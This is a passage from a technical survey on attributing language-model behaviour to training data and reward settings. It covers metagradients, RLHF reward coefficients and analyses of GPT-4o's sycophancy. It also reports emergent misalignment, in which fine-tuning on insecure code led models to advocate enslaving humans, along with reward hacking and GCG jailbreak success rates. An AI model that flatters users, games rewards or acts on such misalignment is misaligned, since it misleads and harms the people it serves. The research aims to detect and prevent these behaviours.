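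The second test was instruction tuning, in which a language model, here Gemma-2B, learns to follow instructions. The candidate training examples came from four datasets and numbered 270,679. The baseline, LESS, ranks examples by how similar their gradients are to those of the target examples at a few checkpoints.

| Training data | BBH (reasoning) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 35.2% | 41.2% |
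| Selected by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Selected by metagradients | 36.7% | 42.5% |

The gains over using all the data are 1.5 and 1.3 percentage points. Engstrom and colleagues also saw signs of overfitting, which isn't surprising because they tuned 270,679 counts to lower the loss on a handful of target examples.

An easy way to tune fewer numbers is to compute each example's weight from its content. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score a chatbot's answers. Its rule uses 4,609 parameters to turn a numerical summary of the text into a weight. The rule did about as well as tuning a separate weight for each of more than 45,000 examples, and it can also weight data that arrives later.

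They trained on 155,577 human preferences with a separate weight for each example, aiming to improve results on questions about science, mathematics and programming. The learned weights reduced the loss on new questions of this kind to 0.578, about 15% below ordinary training. The best competing method, which kept only the examples that TRAK scored highest, reached 0.619.

The target doesn't have to resemble the training loss. In another experiment, the goal was for the reward model to rank chatbots in the same order as people do. Training directly on a smooth version of the rank correlation gave a correlation of only 0.325, compared with 0.541 for the usual loss. Keeping the usual loss and using the rank correlation only to choose the data weights raised the correlation to 0.625.

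### How far to look ahead

Driss and colleagues divided training into at most 20 long segments and updated the data weights after each. The results were significantly worse when they differentiated through single steps instead, which they suggest may explain some earlier failures to learn useful data weights.

Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, seem to have found the opposite. They train a small model to rate pretraining documents, using metagradients that go back through only two updates, and report that four or eight updates gave very similar results. But eight updates is still very few, so their test doesn't show whether hundreds would have changed the results.

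The ratings were useful even with this short horizon. Calian and colleagues discarded the lowest-rated documents and trained models with up to 1 billion weights on the rest. On the Pile, a lightly filtered collection, and on an unfiltered version of the web dataset C4, the largest models matched ordinary training with up to 46.6% less compute. The benefit was small on the standard version of C4, which is already heavily filtered. These savings don't include training the rater, which takes about 58.4% of the compute needed to train one model with 1 billion weights. The method therefore saves compute overall only when the rater is used for several such models or a larger one.

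Methods that don't differentiate through training on the selected data have a different weakness, which *Let the Target Select for Itself* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates for LESS. LESS produces its checkpoints in a brief warm-up run on some of the candidates, and the paper varied only which candidates were used in that run. Between pairs of runs, the top 500 selections had a median overlap of 42% and a minimum of 7%. After training on the selected data, the model scored between 57.35 and 62.57 on a question-answering test, compared with 62.25 after training on all the data. A developer who ran LESS only once could easily attribute a result to the data when it was due to the choice of warm-up candidates.

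### Deciding what data to collect

Derivatives can also help decide what new data to collect. This is most useful when each example takes a lot of work to collect, as in robotics, where a person often has to steer the robot through every demonstration. In *GUILD*, Dass, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) consider a robot that will work somewhere like a private home, where they can record only a few demonstrations. They collect the rest elsewhere and use MAGIC to decide which tasks to demonstrate there.

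A vision-language model first proposes tasks that resemble the target, and people or scripted programs record a few demonstrations of each. MAGIC then estimates how each demonstration affects the loss on the target demonstrations. The average of these estimates over a task's demonstrations gives the expected benefit of adding one more. A sum would favor whichever task already had the most data. The next 6 to 20 demonstrations come from the highest-scoring task, and the cycle repeats. The vision-language model occasionally receives the ranking and proposes new tasks.

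Recomputing the scores matters because a task becomes less useful as its demonstrations accumulate. Each recomputation takes 10 to 15 minutes on four GPUs, partly because the backward pass usually covers only the last 50 to 100 training steps.

In simulation, Dass and colleagues tested three target tasks against four other strategies:

- collecting demonstrations of random tasks
- dividing the demonstrations equally among the tasks that the vision-language model proposed
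- favoring tasks that look similar to the target
- estimating from several training runs how quickly each task's data helps

GUILD matched or beat the best of these on every task. It also beat the average of eight roboticists who planned the data collection themselves, although some did better than GUILD on individual tasks.

On a real robot with four target tasks, GUILD improved average performance by about 25% over equal division. Both strategies used the same vision-language model, so the comparison isolates the value of choosing among its proposals. In a separate test restricted to existing demonstrations of 49 tasks, training on GUILD's selection beat training on all the demonstrations. Each success rate comes from only 20 attempts, so any one could easily be off by ten percentage points.

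The attribution scores were less consistent than these results suggest. Dass and colleagues checked whether datasets with higher average scores produced more successful robots in simulation. The rank correlation between average score and success rate was 0.75 and 0.78 for two target tasks but −0.23 for the third, where success rates varied less. The scores predict a loss on recorded demonstrations, and a robot with a lower loss isn't always better at the task.

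### Derivatives compared with many small runs

Developers usually choose a mixture of data sources without differentiating through training. RegMix (2024) trains hundreds of small *proxy* models on different mixtures, fits a regression that predicts loss from each source's share of the data, and picks the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. CLIMB needs fewer proxies because it narrows the search over several rounds.

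FastMix trains a single proxy and adjusts the shares as it goes. It looks only one step ahead, which gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}}{\partial p_k}=-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{target}}(\theta_{t+1})^\top\nabla L_k(\theta_t),$$

where $L_k$ is the loss on source $k$. This is just the gradient similarity between the source and the target. Tan and colleagues searched for a mixture of 17 sources with each method, then trained a model with 1 billion weights on the result:

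| Method | Proxy models | GPU-hours for the search | Average score on 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastMix | 1 | 1.3 | 48.2 |
| CLIMB | 64 | 71.9 | 47.5 |
| RegMix | 512 | 720.5 | 47.2 |

The difference in compute is very large, but the scores are within a point of each other, and all of them come from Tan and colleagues' own runs. The team acknowledges that looking one step ahead makes the method greedy and sensitive to noise. They also saw some sources matter most early in training and others only much later, which a one-step derivative can't predict.

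Another way to save compute is to avoid differentiating through training. In *MixMin*, Thudi, Rovers and colleagues (2025) train one proxy model on each source, using little compute, then look for the weighted average of the proxies' predictions that best fits the target data. They use those weights as the sources' shares of the training data. If every model were perfect, a model trained on a mixture would predict exactly the same mixture of the separate models' predictions, so the best weights would also be the best shares. Finding the weights is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

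The proxy models MixMin used in practice were far from perfect, but the data shares it chose were still good. Using 0.15% of the final training run's compute, MixMin improved the loss of a model with 410 million weights by 1% to 5% on four targets. RegMix got worse when it had less compute for its proxies, while MixMin performed about as well as before.

Other recent methods do differentiate, with mixed success. *BLADE* (2026) derives its example weights from the implicit formula. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) notes that mixture shares can oscillate when they are adjusted directly during pretraining, because the model sees each document only once and the loss for each source is noisy. The shares may then settle only after the model has trained on much of the data.

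None of these comparisons tests a full backward pass against RegMix. As with hyperparameters, the case for the backward pass is weak when only a few numbers need tuning. For 17 sources, finite differences would take 18 runs. A regression on more runs also covers a wide range of mixtures and can predict results that have no derivative, such as accuracy.

Optimized shares describe which mixture to use next, whereas $D_k-D_j$ describes how the existing model would respond to a small change in the shares. The best mixture therefore doesn't explain the current model either. *Select-then-differentiate* (2026) tuned the shares of two sources for GPT-2. On a multilingual task, the method with the lowest test loss didn't find the shares closest to the intended ones.

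### From small models to large ones

Most of these methods choose data with a small model and then use it to train a larger one. This often works:

| Method | Weights in the model used to choose data | Weights in the models that benefited |
|---|---|---|
| MixMin | 160 million | 410 million, in most cases |
| DataRater | 400 million | 50 million to 1 billion |
| Driss and colleagues | 0.5 billion | 1.5, 3 and 7 billion |

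Calian and colleagues also found that the best fraction of documents to discard was the same at every model size they tried.

Tan and colleagues are more cautious about small proxies. In their experience with industrial data, proxies with fewer than 0.5 billion weights give very noisy shares and favor different sources than larger models do. They saw the same noise with RegMix, so they blame the size of the proxy, not the method. This casts some doubt on their own results, since the 1.3-hour search used a proxy with around 1 million weights.

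A small model is good enough for data selection if it roughly identifies which data helps. Attribution is more demanding because the derivative has to describe the particular large model whose behavior is in question. The tests in the table compare the performance of trained models, not the derivatives at different sizes. Grosse and colleagues' influence estimates give some reason to doubt that a small model's derivatives hold for a large one. The response about being shut down traced back to quite different kinds of text in their smallest and largest models, so a small proxy would have identified the wrong documents.

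## Attributing behavior to reward settings

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data, whereas in the methods covered so far the data existed before training began. The model writes answers, known as *rollouts*, a reward function scores them, and the next update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward is often a weighted sum of components, $r=\sum_k c_kr_k$, such as scores for correctness, politeness and users' approval. Using a coefficient $c_k$ as a metaparameter is complicated, even though it is already a continuous number, because changing it changes the model after the first round, and the changed model then writes different answers in the second.

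### When the model writes its own training data

Suppose a model flatters with probability $p$, and its single weight $\theta$ is the log-odds of $p$. In each round it writes a large batch of answers and earns a reward of $c$ for each flattering one. The update compares each reward with the batch average, as is common, which gives

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,c\,f_t(1-f_t),$$

where $f_t$ is the fraction of the batch that flatters. With $\eta=c=1$ and a starting frequency of 0.1, ten rounds raise the frequency of flattery to 0.296.

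If we hold the rollouts fixed, every $f_t$ is a constant, and the metagradient predicts that raising $c$ to 1.1 will add 0.028 to the final frequency. Retraining with fresh rollouts adds 0.043. The prediction is too small because a larger reward increases flattery in the first round, so the second batch contains more flattery to reward, and the same happens in later rounds.

Fixing the random seed doesn't make the derivative capture how $c$ changes the rollouts. With the seed fixed, a small enough change to $c$ leaves every sampled token the same, so the derivative is the same as with fixed rollouts. A realistic change alters some tokens early on, and the two runs then train on different text. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Snapshot of Influence* that the errors from ignoring this effect may compound exponentially over rounds.

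The *average* result over many runs does change smoothly. Let $D$ be all the rollouts in a run, $P_c(D)$ their probability, and $F(D,c)$ the measurement after training on them with coefficient $c$. Differentiating $\sum_D P_c(D)F(D,c)$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dc}\,\mathbb E[\phi]=\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\partial F}{\partial c}+F\,\frac{\partial\log P_c(D)}{\partial c}\Big].$$

The first term is the metagradient with fixed rollouts. The other is the *score-function term*, which gives credit to the change in $c$ for making some rollouts more likely. It uses the same identity that lets a judge's average verdict serve as a measurement. To compute it, we add up the rounds:

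$$\frac{\partial\log P_c(D)}{\partial c}=\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log p_{\theta_t}(D_t)\,v_t,$$

where $D_t$ is the batch from round $t$ and $v_t$ is the forward-mode derivative of the weights with all earlier rollouts fixed. This estimate is correct on average but very noisy, because it multiplies the final measurement by a sum over every token the model sampled in training.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, reduce the noise by applying the identity to one update at a time. Within a round, a small change $v$ to the weights evolves as

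$$v'=(I-\eta H)\,v+B\,v_{\text{start}},\qquad B=-\eta\,\mathbb E\big[\nabla\ell(y)\,\nabla\log p(y)^\top\big].$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the training loss on rollout $y$, and $v_{\text{start}}$ is the change at the start of the round, when the model wrote its batch. The first part is the usual Jacobian, and $B$ describes how the average update shifts because the altered model writes different rollouts. Multiplying by $B$ requires only inner products with gradients. Liu, Tang and colleagues derive this for the removal of one rollout, and extending it to a reward coefficient only requires adding a direct effect at each step. In the flattery example, including the sampling effect raises the predicted increase from 0.028 to 0.040. The remaining gap to 0.043 arises because a derivative only approximates the effect of a 10% change.

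It's less clear how much the sampling effect matters in practice. Liu, Tang and colleagues removed random sets of 4,096 records from the training of two simulated robots and retrained with fresh rollouts. The LDS was 0.192 and 0.218 with the sampling effect, and 0.191 and 0.218 without it. They also removed single records from training on FrozenLake, a small grid game, using a learning rate 50 times as high. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.687 with the sampling effect and 0.461 without it, though the lower figure has a standard error of 0.161.

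These tests covered only two rounds, so the altered model had little chance to generate its own training data. In the flattery example, holding the rollouts fixed misses about 4% of the weight's derivative after two rounds but 31% after ten. Liu, Tang and colleagues also prove that the sampling effect can stay small over many rounds, but they assume a learning rate that falls in proportion to one over the number of rounds. Their language-model experiment ran for 300 rounds.

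### A case with an exact answer

Training on human feedback usually includes a penalty for drifting away from a *reference model*, often the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward is reliable. For a prompt $x$, training tries to maximize

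$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ gives the model's probability for each answer and the KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's answers. Now define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

with $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy.

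This makes the effect of a reward coefficient easy to calculate. Taking the logarithm of $\pi^*$ and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial\log\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\partial c_k}=\frac{r_k(x,y)-\mathbb E[r_k]}{\beta}.$$

Let $b(y)$ be 1 if the answer shows the behavior and 0 otherwise, so that the behavior's frequency is $f=\mathbb E[b]$. Then

$$\frac{df}{dc_k}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(b,r_k)}{\beta}.$$

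A behavior therefore becomes more common if answers that show it score higher on that component than other answers to the same prompt. With many prompts, we compute the covariance within each prompt and then average across prompts. If we pooled all the answers first, a component that gives higher scores on easy questions could appear to reward flattery only because the model flatters more on those questions.

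Suppose a model flatters in 20% of its answers, a reward component scores flattering answers 0.8 higher than others, and $\beta=0.1$. The covariance between flattery and the component's score is $0.2\times0.8\times0.8=0.128$, and dividing by $\beta$ gives a derivative of 1.28. Raising the component's coefficient by 0.05 should therefore raise the frequency of flattery by about 0.064, to 0.264.

The exact answer is 0.272 if the component gives all flattering answers one score and all other answers another, because the change then multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{0.05\times0.8/0.1}=1.49$. For larger changes it's better to predict the log-odds, which in this case rise in exact proportion to the coefficient. If the coefficient rises by 0.5, the linear prediction for the frequency is 0.840 and the exact answer is 0.932.

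The derivative for the penalty itself involves the total reward:

$$\frac{df}{d\beta}=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(b,r)}{\beta^2}.$$

If other components offset most of the 0.8, so that flattering answers earn only 0.3 more in total, this derivative is −4.8. Raising $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.11 should then lower the frequency from 0.2 to 0.152 by linear estimate, compared with an exact value of 0.160. Doubling every coefficient has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so rescaling the rewards also changes the strength of the penalty relative to the rewards.

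The formula needs no backward pass. A developer can sample answers from the finished model, score each one with the component, and have a judge decide which answers flatter. The judge's verdict doesn't have to be differentiable. Because the estimate relies on sampled answers, it is poor for very rare behaviors.

### How far training is from the optimum

The covariance formula assumes that training has found the best possible policy, while a real run may stop well short of it. Suppose the one-weight model is at its optimum, with a flattery frequency of 0.2 and $\beta=0.1$. We change a coefficient slightly and continue training by gradient ascent on the average reward minus the penalty. After $T$ rounds, the model has completed

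$$1-\big(1-\eta\beta f(1-f)\big)^T$$

of its eventual response. With $\eta=1$, that is 15% after 10 rounds and 80% after 100. A smaller penalty makes the predicted response larger but also makes the model slower to reach it. The implicit formula has the same problem in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

Runs differ in how far they end up from the optimum, but a developer can check the distance. At the optimum, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for answers to the same prompt rises linearly with the reward, with slope $1/\beta$. If $\beta=0.1$, the slope should be 10. If it is only 3, the model has responded to the reward much less than the formula assumes, and the formula's predictions are probably too large. If the relationship isn't close to linear, the formula predicts that model's behavior poorly.

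Without a penalty, the optimum can be useless for attribution. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) shows that when several actions are equally good, a small change in the reward can abruptly change the optimal policy. In other cases, changing the reward slightly doesn't change the optimum at all. The first flattery example had no penalty, so its best policy is to flatter every time for any positive $c$, and the derivative of the optimum is zero. But after ten rounds of training, the derivative of the flattery frequency was 0.399.

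Another limitation is that $\pi^*$ treats every prompt separately. The formula predicts that a reward given only on coding questions has no effect on medical ones. But a network uses the same weights for both, so rewarding one can change behavior on the other. A metagradient can capture this effect because it is computed through the shared weights.

### Designing rewards for long tasks

An agent that takes many actions needs a version of the covariance formula that accounts for each action's later consequences. *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2024) derives one for *bilevel* problems, in which the outer problem is to choose a reward and the inner problem is to train an agent on it. In reward shaping, for example, the agent might earn extra reward for approaching a goal, while the outer objective depends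 only on whether it arrives.

Their agent gets a bonus for keeping its actions random, with strength $\tau$, which plays the role of $\beta$. If $x$ is a reward parameter, the derivative of the optimal policy is

$$\frac{\partial\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\partial x}=\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\tau}\Big[\frac{\partial Q^*(s,a)}{\partial x}-\frac{\partial V^*(s)}{\partial x}\Big].$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the total future reward, including the bonus, that the agent can expect from situation $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same total if the agent takes action $a$ first. To find their derivatives, we treat $\partial r/\partial x$ as a reward and sum it along the agent's paths, with later steps counting for less. An action becomes more likely if it leads to more of this reward than the agent's average action does. For a one-step task, this is the covariance formula with a uniform reference policy.

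A standard implicit derivative would need second derivatives and an invertible Hessian, which reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee. Yang, Gao and Yuan avoid both requirements by differentiating the equation that $V^*$ satisfies. That equation always has exactly one solution because later rewards are discounted. The resulting algorithms worked on Atari games and simulated robots. The theory assumes a finite number of situations and an agent that can choose its action probabilities separately in each one. A language model's situation is all the text so far, and it can't choose its probabilities separately for each text because the same weights determine all of them.

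### Meta-gradients through a few updates

*Meta-gradient reinforcement learning* differentiates through the agent's actual updates, though usually only a few of them, and doesn't assume that the agent has reached an optimum. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, used it to tune an agent's discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, and a second setting for how far the agent relies on its own estimates of future reward. After the agent updated on one batch of experience, they differentiated its performance on another batch with respect to both settings.

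They replaced the forward-mode recurrence with

$$v'=\mu v+\frac{\partial h}{\partial z},$$

in which a single number $\mu$ stands in for the whole Jacobian. In their Atari experiments $\mu$ was zero, so the calculation included only the immediate effect of the latest update. No later training batch enters such a calculation, so the score-function term for training data drops out, but so does every delayed effect of the settings.

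Even so, tuning both settings by meta-gradients raised the median score over 57 Atari games to 292.9% of human performance, from 211.9% with a hand-tuned discount factor. When the games started in a different way, the gain was smaller, from 257.1% to 287.6%. The agent needed the current discount factor as an input. In a version that tuned only the discount factor, the median fell from 267.9% to 183% without this input, probably because the agent's estimates of future reward lagged behind the changing setting.

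According to *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021), most work of this kind still differentiated through only one update, although differentiating through several could improve performance. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) differentiated through several and used a neural network to learn the target of the agent's updates. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh et al. used toy problems to learn an entire update rule, which then worked on Atari games not used to learn it.

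*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) greatly expanded this approach. Hundreds of agents trained in parallel, each in its own environment, and shared a network that defined their loss. Meta-gradients of the agents' performance adjusted the network. The resulting rule matched or beat the best hand-designed methods on several benchmarks, including environments it hadn't trained on. The team made every part of training deterministic and used recursive checkpointing, much as REPLAY does. They also used a technique from *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) that combines forward and backward differentiation to cut memory use more than tenfold in some setups.

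These systems show that derivatives through reinforcement learning can be useful at large scale. But as with other kinds of tuning, this is only weak evidence that a single derivative could explain a finished model.

### Attribution to preference labels and rollouts

Instead of asking about a reward coefficient, a developer can ask which *feedback data* taught a behavior. These data include people's preferences between pairs of answers, which train the reward model, and the scored rollouts, which train the language model. (*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "reward attribution" for something else, namely deciding which tokens or steps of a rollout should receive the credit for its reward.)

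For preference labels, *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) measures how each label affects a reward model's performance. Its influence scores detected complex biases among labelers and helped guide non-experts toward experts' judgments. This attributes the reward model's errors to labels, but not the final language model's behavior. The covariance formula could supply the missing link. If $w_i$ is the weight on label $i$, an influence function estimates $\partial r/\partial w_i$, the label's effect on the reward of each answer, and

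$$\frac{df}{dw_i}=\frac1\beta\operatorname{Cov}\Big(b,\frac{\partial r}{\partial w_i}\Big).$$

The result would inherit the errors of both formulas, so it would need checking by retraining both models without the suspect labels.

Rollout attribution has been tested in more experiments. Hu and colleagues score the rollouts within a single round of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, by how similar their gradients are to the gradient of a chosen measurement. In FrozenLake, many of the most harmful records had badly wrong *advantage estimates*, the algorithm's estimates of how much better an action is than average. Often even the sign was wrong, so training encouraged a bad move or discouraged a good one.

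Removing harmful records in every round let training match ordinary results in 20% to 67% fewer rounds across several games and control tasks. Removing records at random made training worse than using all of them. Hu and colleagues also trained a language model with 2.7 billion weights to write less toxic text. Filtering discarded about half the rollouts and reduced total running time roughly fourfold. They acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning, so we can't infer from a rollout's high score how the model would have turned out without it.

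Liu, Tang and colleagues tried to answer that question over several rounds. In a lunar-landing game, they found rollouts that looked harmful at first but helped in the long run. Their filtering method, RINSE, trains for a few rounds, scores the rollouts by their effect at the end, removes the worst, and retrains on the rest. It leaves out the sampling effect to save computation. On six games and control tasks, RINSE needed on average 42.8% fewer rollouts than ordinary training to reach the same performance. But scoring and retraining roughly doubled the time per round on most tasks, and on two tasks RINSE took longer overall than ordinary training.

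They also repeated the toxicity experiment, using one classifier for the reward and a different one for the test. RINSE removed 10% of the rollouts and reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as ordinary training, and more than twice as fast as Hu and colleagues' method with the same share removed. At the same level of toxicity, the text was no less fluent and no more repetitive. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) also reports that filtering rollouts by approximate attribution makes language-model training more efficient than standard PPO.

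There is fairly good evidence that attribution can find rollouts that slow training down, but weaker evidence that it can explain a finished model. Liu, Tang and colleagues measured an LDS of about 0.2 over two rounds, far below what MAGIC achieves on fixed datasets, even though they averaged 32 retrained models for each removal.

### Attribution to reward coefficients

Two investigations at OpenAI linked unwanted behavior to particular reward components, but neither computed a derivative. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

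The covariance formula shows how this could happen. In an invented example, suppose the primary reward scores flattering answers 0.5 lower and the user ratings score them 0.3 higher, with $\beta=0.1$ and a flattery frequency of 0.2. Adding the user ratings with a coefficient of 0.1 raises the frequency to 0.252. If the primary reward's coefficient also falls by 0.1, the frequency reaches 0.357. A new component can therefore do more harm by reducing another component's weight than through its own scores. OpenAI had tested the changes individually, and each had looked beneficial. The survey's advice to check the behavior that a combination of rewards produces would have applied here.

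OpenAI's other investigation used a method closer to the covariance formula. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) compares rollouts that mentioned these creatures with rollouts for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the rollouts that mentioned creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

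Comparing answers to the same task gives the sign of the within-prompt covariance but not its size. The covariance formula would also have missed much of the spread of goblin mentions. The Nerdy reward applied only when the prompt asked for that personality, yet goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when the prompt did not. Some model-written answers containing goblins also ended up in later fine-tuning data, giving the habit another way to spread. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data together, so the separate effect of the reward remains unknown.

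The direct way to measure that effect is to retrain from the same checkpoint with a different coefficient, using several seeds because the rollouts will differ. A reward usually has few enough components to make this practical, and the measurement includes both the sampling effect and the spread to other prompts. The covariance formula can help choose which component to test first.

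## Tracing harmful behavior to its training data

A model can learn unwanted behavior from fixed training examples as well as from rewards, and researchers have run more attribution experiments on examples than on rewards. Nearly all of these experiments use the implicit formula or compare gradients. The main exception is the biosecurity calculation by Quirke and colleagues, who differentiated through fine-tuning but studied hazardous knowledge rather than misbehavior.

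Most of this work studies emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow harmful fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned a model to write code with security vulnerabilities that the prompts didn't ask for. The model then advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or financial advice can also cause emergent misalignment.

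Emergent misalignment is a good test for attribution because the training runs are short enough to repeat and the harmful answers share little wording with the examples that cause them. Measurements of misalignment are less reliable. Researchers usually ask the model a few open-ended questions and have a second model judge the answers. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that longer prompts substantially change the measured rate.

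### Which bad advice does the most harm

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked whether all harmful examples contribute equally to harmful behavior. They used LoRA to fine-tune OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. This raised the share of misaligned answers to the test questions from less than 5% to about 45%.

To get a gradient from the judge's verdicts, they sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and had the judge score each answer from 0 to 9. They weighted the gradient of each answer's log-probability by the answer's score minus the average score for that question. Subtracting the average mostly cancels the effect of features that all the answers share, such as being in English.

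They scored the training examples with the implicit formula, using EK-FAC, and separately by the cosine similarity of gradients at the final checkpoint. Neither method differentiates through training. MAGIC, which does, should be feasible here because the run had only about 370 steps.

To check the scores, they removed a fifth of the examples and retrained with 12 combinations of starting weights and data order. They also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful requests and answers:

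| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None, or a random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% (EK-FAC) | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% (EK-FAC) | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20% (WildGuard) | no significant change |
| Least harmful 20% (WildGuard) | about 47% |

The scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. When Paulo and colleagues trained separate models on each tenth of the data, misalignment generally rose with the predicted influence. Compared with training on a random tenth, training on the top tenth raised the misalignment rate by 20 percentage points, and training on the bottom tenth lowered it by 20 points. Gradient similarity did nearly as well as EK-FAC.

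It is still unclear what makes an example influential. Overconfident and plainly wrong advice tended to have higher influence scores, but selecting examples by these properties changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence did. More and less influential examples differ partly in how well they teach the bad advice itself. After training on only the least influential fifth, the model gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all the examples.

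The scores also depend on the model. Scores from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for a dataset of bad advice about cars, and some were negative for career and education advice. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores was generally less effective than filtering it with OLMo's own scores.

### Attribution to a concept

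In Concept Influence, Kowal and colleagues applied the implicit formula to their measure of a concept's strength in the model's activations, $\langle\mathbf v,a(x)\rangle$. They approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC and tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the four fine-tuning datasets was half harmless examples and half misaligned opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice or faulty math solutions. They ranked the examples, retrained on part of the ranking, and had a judge rate from 0 to 100 how "evil" or sycophantic the new model was.

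Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on every dataset. On the insecure-code dataset, a model trained on all the data had an evil score of about 1, while a model trained on a small, high-scoring subset scored roughly ten times as high. A developer who tested only the first model could easily have missed how harmful some of the examples were.

Kowal and colleagues also derived two cheaper methods from the formula. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, and ignoring how the activations on different inputs depend on shared weights, leaves

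$$-\mathbf v^\top\nabla_a\ell_i.$$

This is positive if fitting the example would push the activations toward the concept. *Projection difference* estimates that push by subtracting the activations on the model's own answer from those on the training answer. *Vector filter* uses only the activations on the training answer, so it doesn't account for whether the model already behaves that way.

For 1,000 examples, vector filter took 57 seconds, projection difference 142 seconds and Concept Influence 1,170 seconds, not counting the Hessian approximation. The faster methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions. They did much worse on the math mistakes, where vector filter sometimes failed completely.

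### Gradient similarity on a million examples

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) leave out the curvature and compare only gradients. They compute each training example's gradient for just the last four blocks of the model, compress it, and score the example by its similarity to the gradients of harmful answers.

They first tested this on a Qwen model and a Mistral model that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code. They collected clearly misaligned answers from each model to questions unrelated to programming, then scored 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 60.4% of the time for Qwen and 86.5% of the time for Mistral, compared with 50% by chance.

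This is evidence that the code and the harmful answers are connected, but the test involved no retraining. The secure examples weren't in either model's fine-tuning data, so the test also doesn't show which insecure examples contributed most.

Their larger experiment did include retraining. They took Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples, and removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of known unsafe responses. They then fine-tuned three small models and attacked them with GCG, which appends an optimized string of text to a harmful request. The attack succeeded at these rates:

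| Model | All the data | Filtered by a language-model judge | Filtered by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Gradient filtering also beat an earlier gradient method and mostly preserved the models' other abilities. Scoring the whole dataset took about an hour on eight H100 processors.

The scores helped choose safer data, but they aren't attributions for the models that Reddy and colleagues attacked, because all the gradients came from a separate model with 0.6 billion weights. The removed examples included many failed attempts to run code and many arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues treat these patterns as suggestive and don't claim that they cause unsafe behavior.

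*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares the gradients of a single attention layer on 400 insecure-code examples with those on 400 educational ones. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) uses gradients with respect to activations, on the grounds that gradients with respect to weights are noisy and take too much computation. It applies them to harmful content and poisoned data.

### When attribution earns its cost

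A developer could also look for the data responsible for a harmful behavior with a language-model judge or a *probe*, a direction in the model's activations that separates one kind of text from another. These simpler methods often work better.

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a team mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on the mixture, removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest, and retrained:

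| Method | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| No removal | 18.72% |
| Random removal | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 12.15% |
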